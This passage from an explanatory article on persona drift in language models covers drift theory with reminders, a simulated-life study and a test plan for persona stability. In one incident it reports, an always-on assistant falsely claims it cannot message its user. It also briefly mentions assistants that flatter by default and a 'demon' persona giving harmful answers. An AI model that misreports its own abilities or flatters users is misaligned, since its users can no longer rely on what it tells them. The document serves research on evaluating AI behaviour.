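Reminders need no such access. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested them alongside a simple theory of drift. They measured drift, D, as the difference between a model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's for the same conversation, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The theory describes how D changes from turn to turn:

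D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

The function g is the systematic change, η is bounded noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. Drift is in equilibrium when the expected change is zero.

For example, suppose g(D) = 2 − 0.5D and there is no noise. Starting from 0, drift rises to 2, 3 and 3.5 and levels off at 4. One reminder that removes 1 unit lowers it to 3, but it then rises to 3.5 and 3.75 on its way back to 4. A reminder that removes 0.5 on every turn lowers the equilibrium from 4 to 3. If the theory is right, an occasional reminder reduces drift only temporarily, and a lasting reduction requires regular reminders.

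Dongre and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen 2 7B. In one task, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while the user made conflicting requests. In another, it played a customer of a shop or an airline. Drift fluctuated within a bounded range. In the customer task, reminders on turns 4 and 7 lowered average drift by 6 to 12 per cent and raised a judge's ratings from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

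The evidence for an equilibrium is weaker. The researchers fitted a straight line, change = a + bD(t), to the turns of the rewriting task, where D(t) is the drift at turn t and the change is D(t+1) − D(t). They interpreted a negative b as a force pulling drift back toward equilibrium. But D(t) appears on both sides of this equation, the same problem that biased the measured pull between debating models. If drift were independent noise around a fixed level, b would be about −1 even without such a force. Their estimates for the two Llama models ranged from −1.0 to −2.4.

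A slope below −2 would mean that deviations grow each turn, which is inconsistent with a stable equilibrium. More likely, eight turns are too few to estimate the slope. With reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one.

The line could also stay flat while the persona changed, because GPT-4.1 read the same conversation. If the conversation shifted both models equally, the difference between them would stay the same. Ten turns are also too few to show what happens over a hundred, where Luz de Araujo and colleagues still saw characters fading. The results do support trying reminders.

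Ding and colleagues also found that a single reminder of about 78 tokens restored the assistant manner in nearly every model. But the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which is close to the answer the judge was looking for. In separate tests of whether models kept to a required output format, an unrelated message with the same structure worked equally well.

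### Personas that plan their own lives

A deployed model comes closest to a closed loop when it runs a persona with no user and no tools. In *AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026), eight models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, each continued the life of the same invented person for 40 simulated days. Each model wrote five events a day, and its earlier events and summaries shaped the later ones. In the expected failure, which Li calls self-locking, new events keep appearing but the person's life returns to the same places, relationships and unresolved choices.

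Li sorted the 200 events from each model into categories of action. For every five-day stretch, Li calculated the percentage of events whose category had appeared before that stretch. The average was between 95.2 and 97.6 per cent, and every model passed 90 per cent by day 11.

These figures can't distinguish a persona locked into a pattern from one with no memory at all, because each model's events fell into only 10 or 11 categories. If a persona picked among ten categories at random every time, any given category would have a 93 per cent chance of having appeared after 25 events. That persona would average about 96 per cent on this measure and pass 90 per cent around day 10.

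Li's second count, which grouped events into finer themes, is more informative. Each model produced between 24 and 42 themes in 200 events, but the last ten days, with 50 events, added only two to eight new ones. This suggests that the lives were running out of new material, although real people's days are repetitive too and the study had no human comparison. Each model was run only once, with one persona, so the results can't show whether separate runs would have converged on the same life.

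Raising the temperature of one model, Doubao, from 0.75 to 1.0 didn't add any categories. Li's company cut repeated themes from 62 to 39 per cent in a single comparison, but it keeps its method secret.

### When the persona's description goes missing

A persona can also disappear simply because the model receives repeated automated messages. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines an always-on assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software regularly sent it "heartbeat" messages asking it to check for anything that needed attention. After a series of these, the assistant began to speak of Paul as someone else and claimed that it couldn't message its user.

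The loop appeared to wear away the persona because the software sent Paul's description when a session started but omitted it whenever the session resumed. When Fraile Navarro repeated the heartbeats with the description in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident, none of 46 tests failed.

Leaving out the description reproduced at least one symptom in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of 20 when it was always present. Fifteen heartbeats were no worse than one. Recent conversation also mattered. After a person had talked with Paul about himself, the assistant stayed in character in all 20 tests, even without the description.

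Correcting the assistant restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 affected sessions, and an apparent recovery could be misleading. In follow-up tests that asked who was speaking, the model answered as Paul in only 1 of 18 sessions that appeared to have recovered, compared with all 17 control sessions. The study covers one model and one piece of software, but its results are a good reason to check the prompt before attributing a failure to the loop.

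### A test plan

The first step is to record exactly what the model receives at the start, middle and end of some real sessions. The test loop should then use the same system prompt, memory rules, tools and automated messages. Saved messages or a second model can stand in for users, but the second model may itself influence the persona.

Running the model with all outside text removed is also a useful stress test of the loop, though an upset or insistent user may move a persona more than having no outside text does. Tests of any assistant open to the public should include emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature.

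Ding and colleagues' method of questioning a copy of the context works well for the measurements. Evaluators should copy the context at several points in each session, and also ask the same questions in a fresh context and in one padded with filler. The padded context shows how much of any change comes from length alone.

The number of sessions needed depends on the smallest problem worth finding. If none of n independent sessions fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 sessions. If fresh contexts pass a test 98 per cent of the time, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 93 per cent requires about 270 sessions in each condition, while detecting a fall to 80 per cent requires only about 45.

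For the embedding measure, a style encoder can compare each late answer with the average of many fresh answers to the same question. The behavioural measure should test what the persona's job requires. For example, a tutor might have to ask questions before giving solutions, and a support agent might have to refuse certain refunds. At least one check should be mechanical, such as a test of whether the output has the required format, and judges from two model families should score the rest. Asking directly who is speaking catches the kind of failure Fraile Navarro found.

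The thresholds for embeddings and behaviour should both be set in advance. For embeddings, a reasonable limit is the distance that only 5 per cent of a new sample of fresh answers exceed. If clearly more than 5 per cent of late answers exceed it, someone should read them, because the change may be harmless. For behaviour, the limit is the largest fall in performance that the operator would accept, and a larger fall should trigger a response. If ten independent measurement points each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. Choosing one point as the main test avoids this problem.

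| Finding | First response | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The description is missing from some prompts | Send it on every turn | Ask the model who is speaking |
| An assigned persona fades during tasks | Repeat the description regularly | Compare with an unrelated message of the same length |
| Sessions keep returning to the same themes | Supply new text from outside throughout | Count new themes in later rounds |
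| The change persists despite reminders | Restart from original documents, without the model's own summary | Repeat the questions in the new session |
| The default persona drifts in an open model | Limit activations along the axis | Use new harmful prompts and ordinary tasks |

Fresh input has to keep arriving and be retained in the model's memory. In the conversations Kong and colleagues studied, an occasional unrelated passage changed the course of the runs only briefly. Restarting is the surest way to remove the effects of context, but it also discards useful information, and if the drifted model writes a summary to preserve that information, the summary may bring the drift back.

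### Stability, quality and variety

A persona can pass all these tests and still be a bad one. The characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study became safer as they faded, because they refused more unsafe requests. If an assistant flatters people by default, keeping its persona stable preserves the flattery. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance from the default doesn't measure how bad a persona is.

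The operator has to decide what the persona should be like before measuring whether it stays that way, because sometimes it isn't clear which version is better. For example, a model that names Python as its favourite language loses marks in Ding and colleagues' test because its developers trained it to say that it has no preferences, but some users might find the direct answer more useful.

How similar the sessions should be depends on the purpose. An assistant should be equally honest and keep the same limits with everyone, whatever they talked about earlier. Its poems and business ideas can vary, and asking for several answers at once can restore some of that variety.

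Personas in a simulation should stay distinct from one another. Suppose a researcher polls 500 simulated voters with different backgrounds, holding a long conversation with each. If every voter drifts towards the same default, the result is mode collapse, and the poll mostly measures the model's own opinions. The 41 per cent loss of distinguishing patterns suggests that this would partly happen over a hundred rounds.

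The tests therefore need a minimum cross-run similarity for the assistant's conduct and a maximum for the simulated voters, set at the similarity between real people. Each voter should still remain consistent. A poll can avoid much of the problem by asking each question in a fresh context, with only the voter's description. A study of how opinions change during a conversation can't do this, so it has to measure the fading and allow for it.
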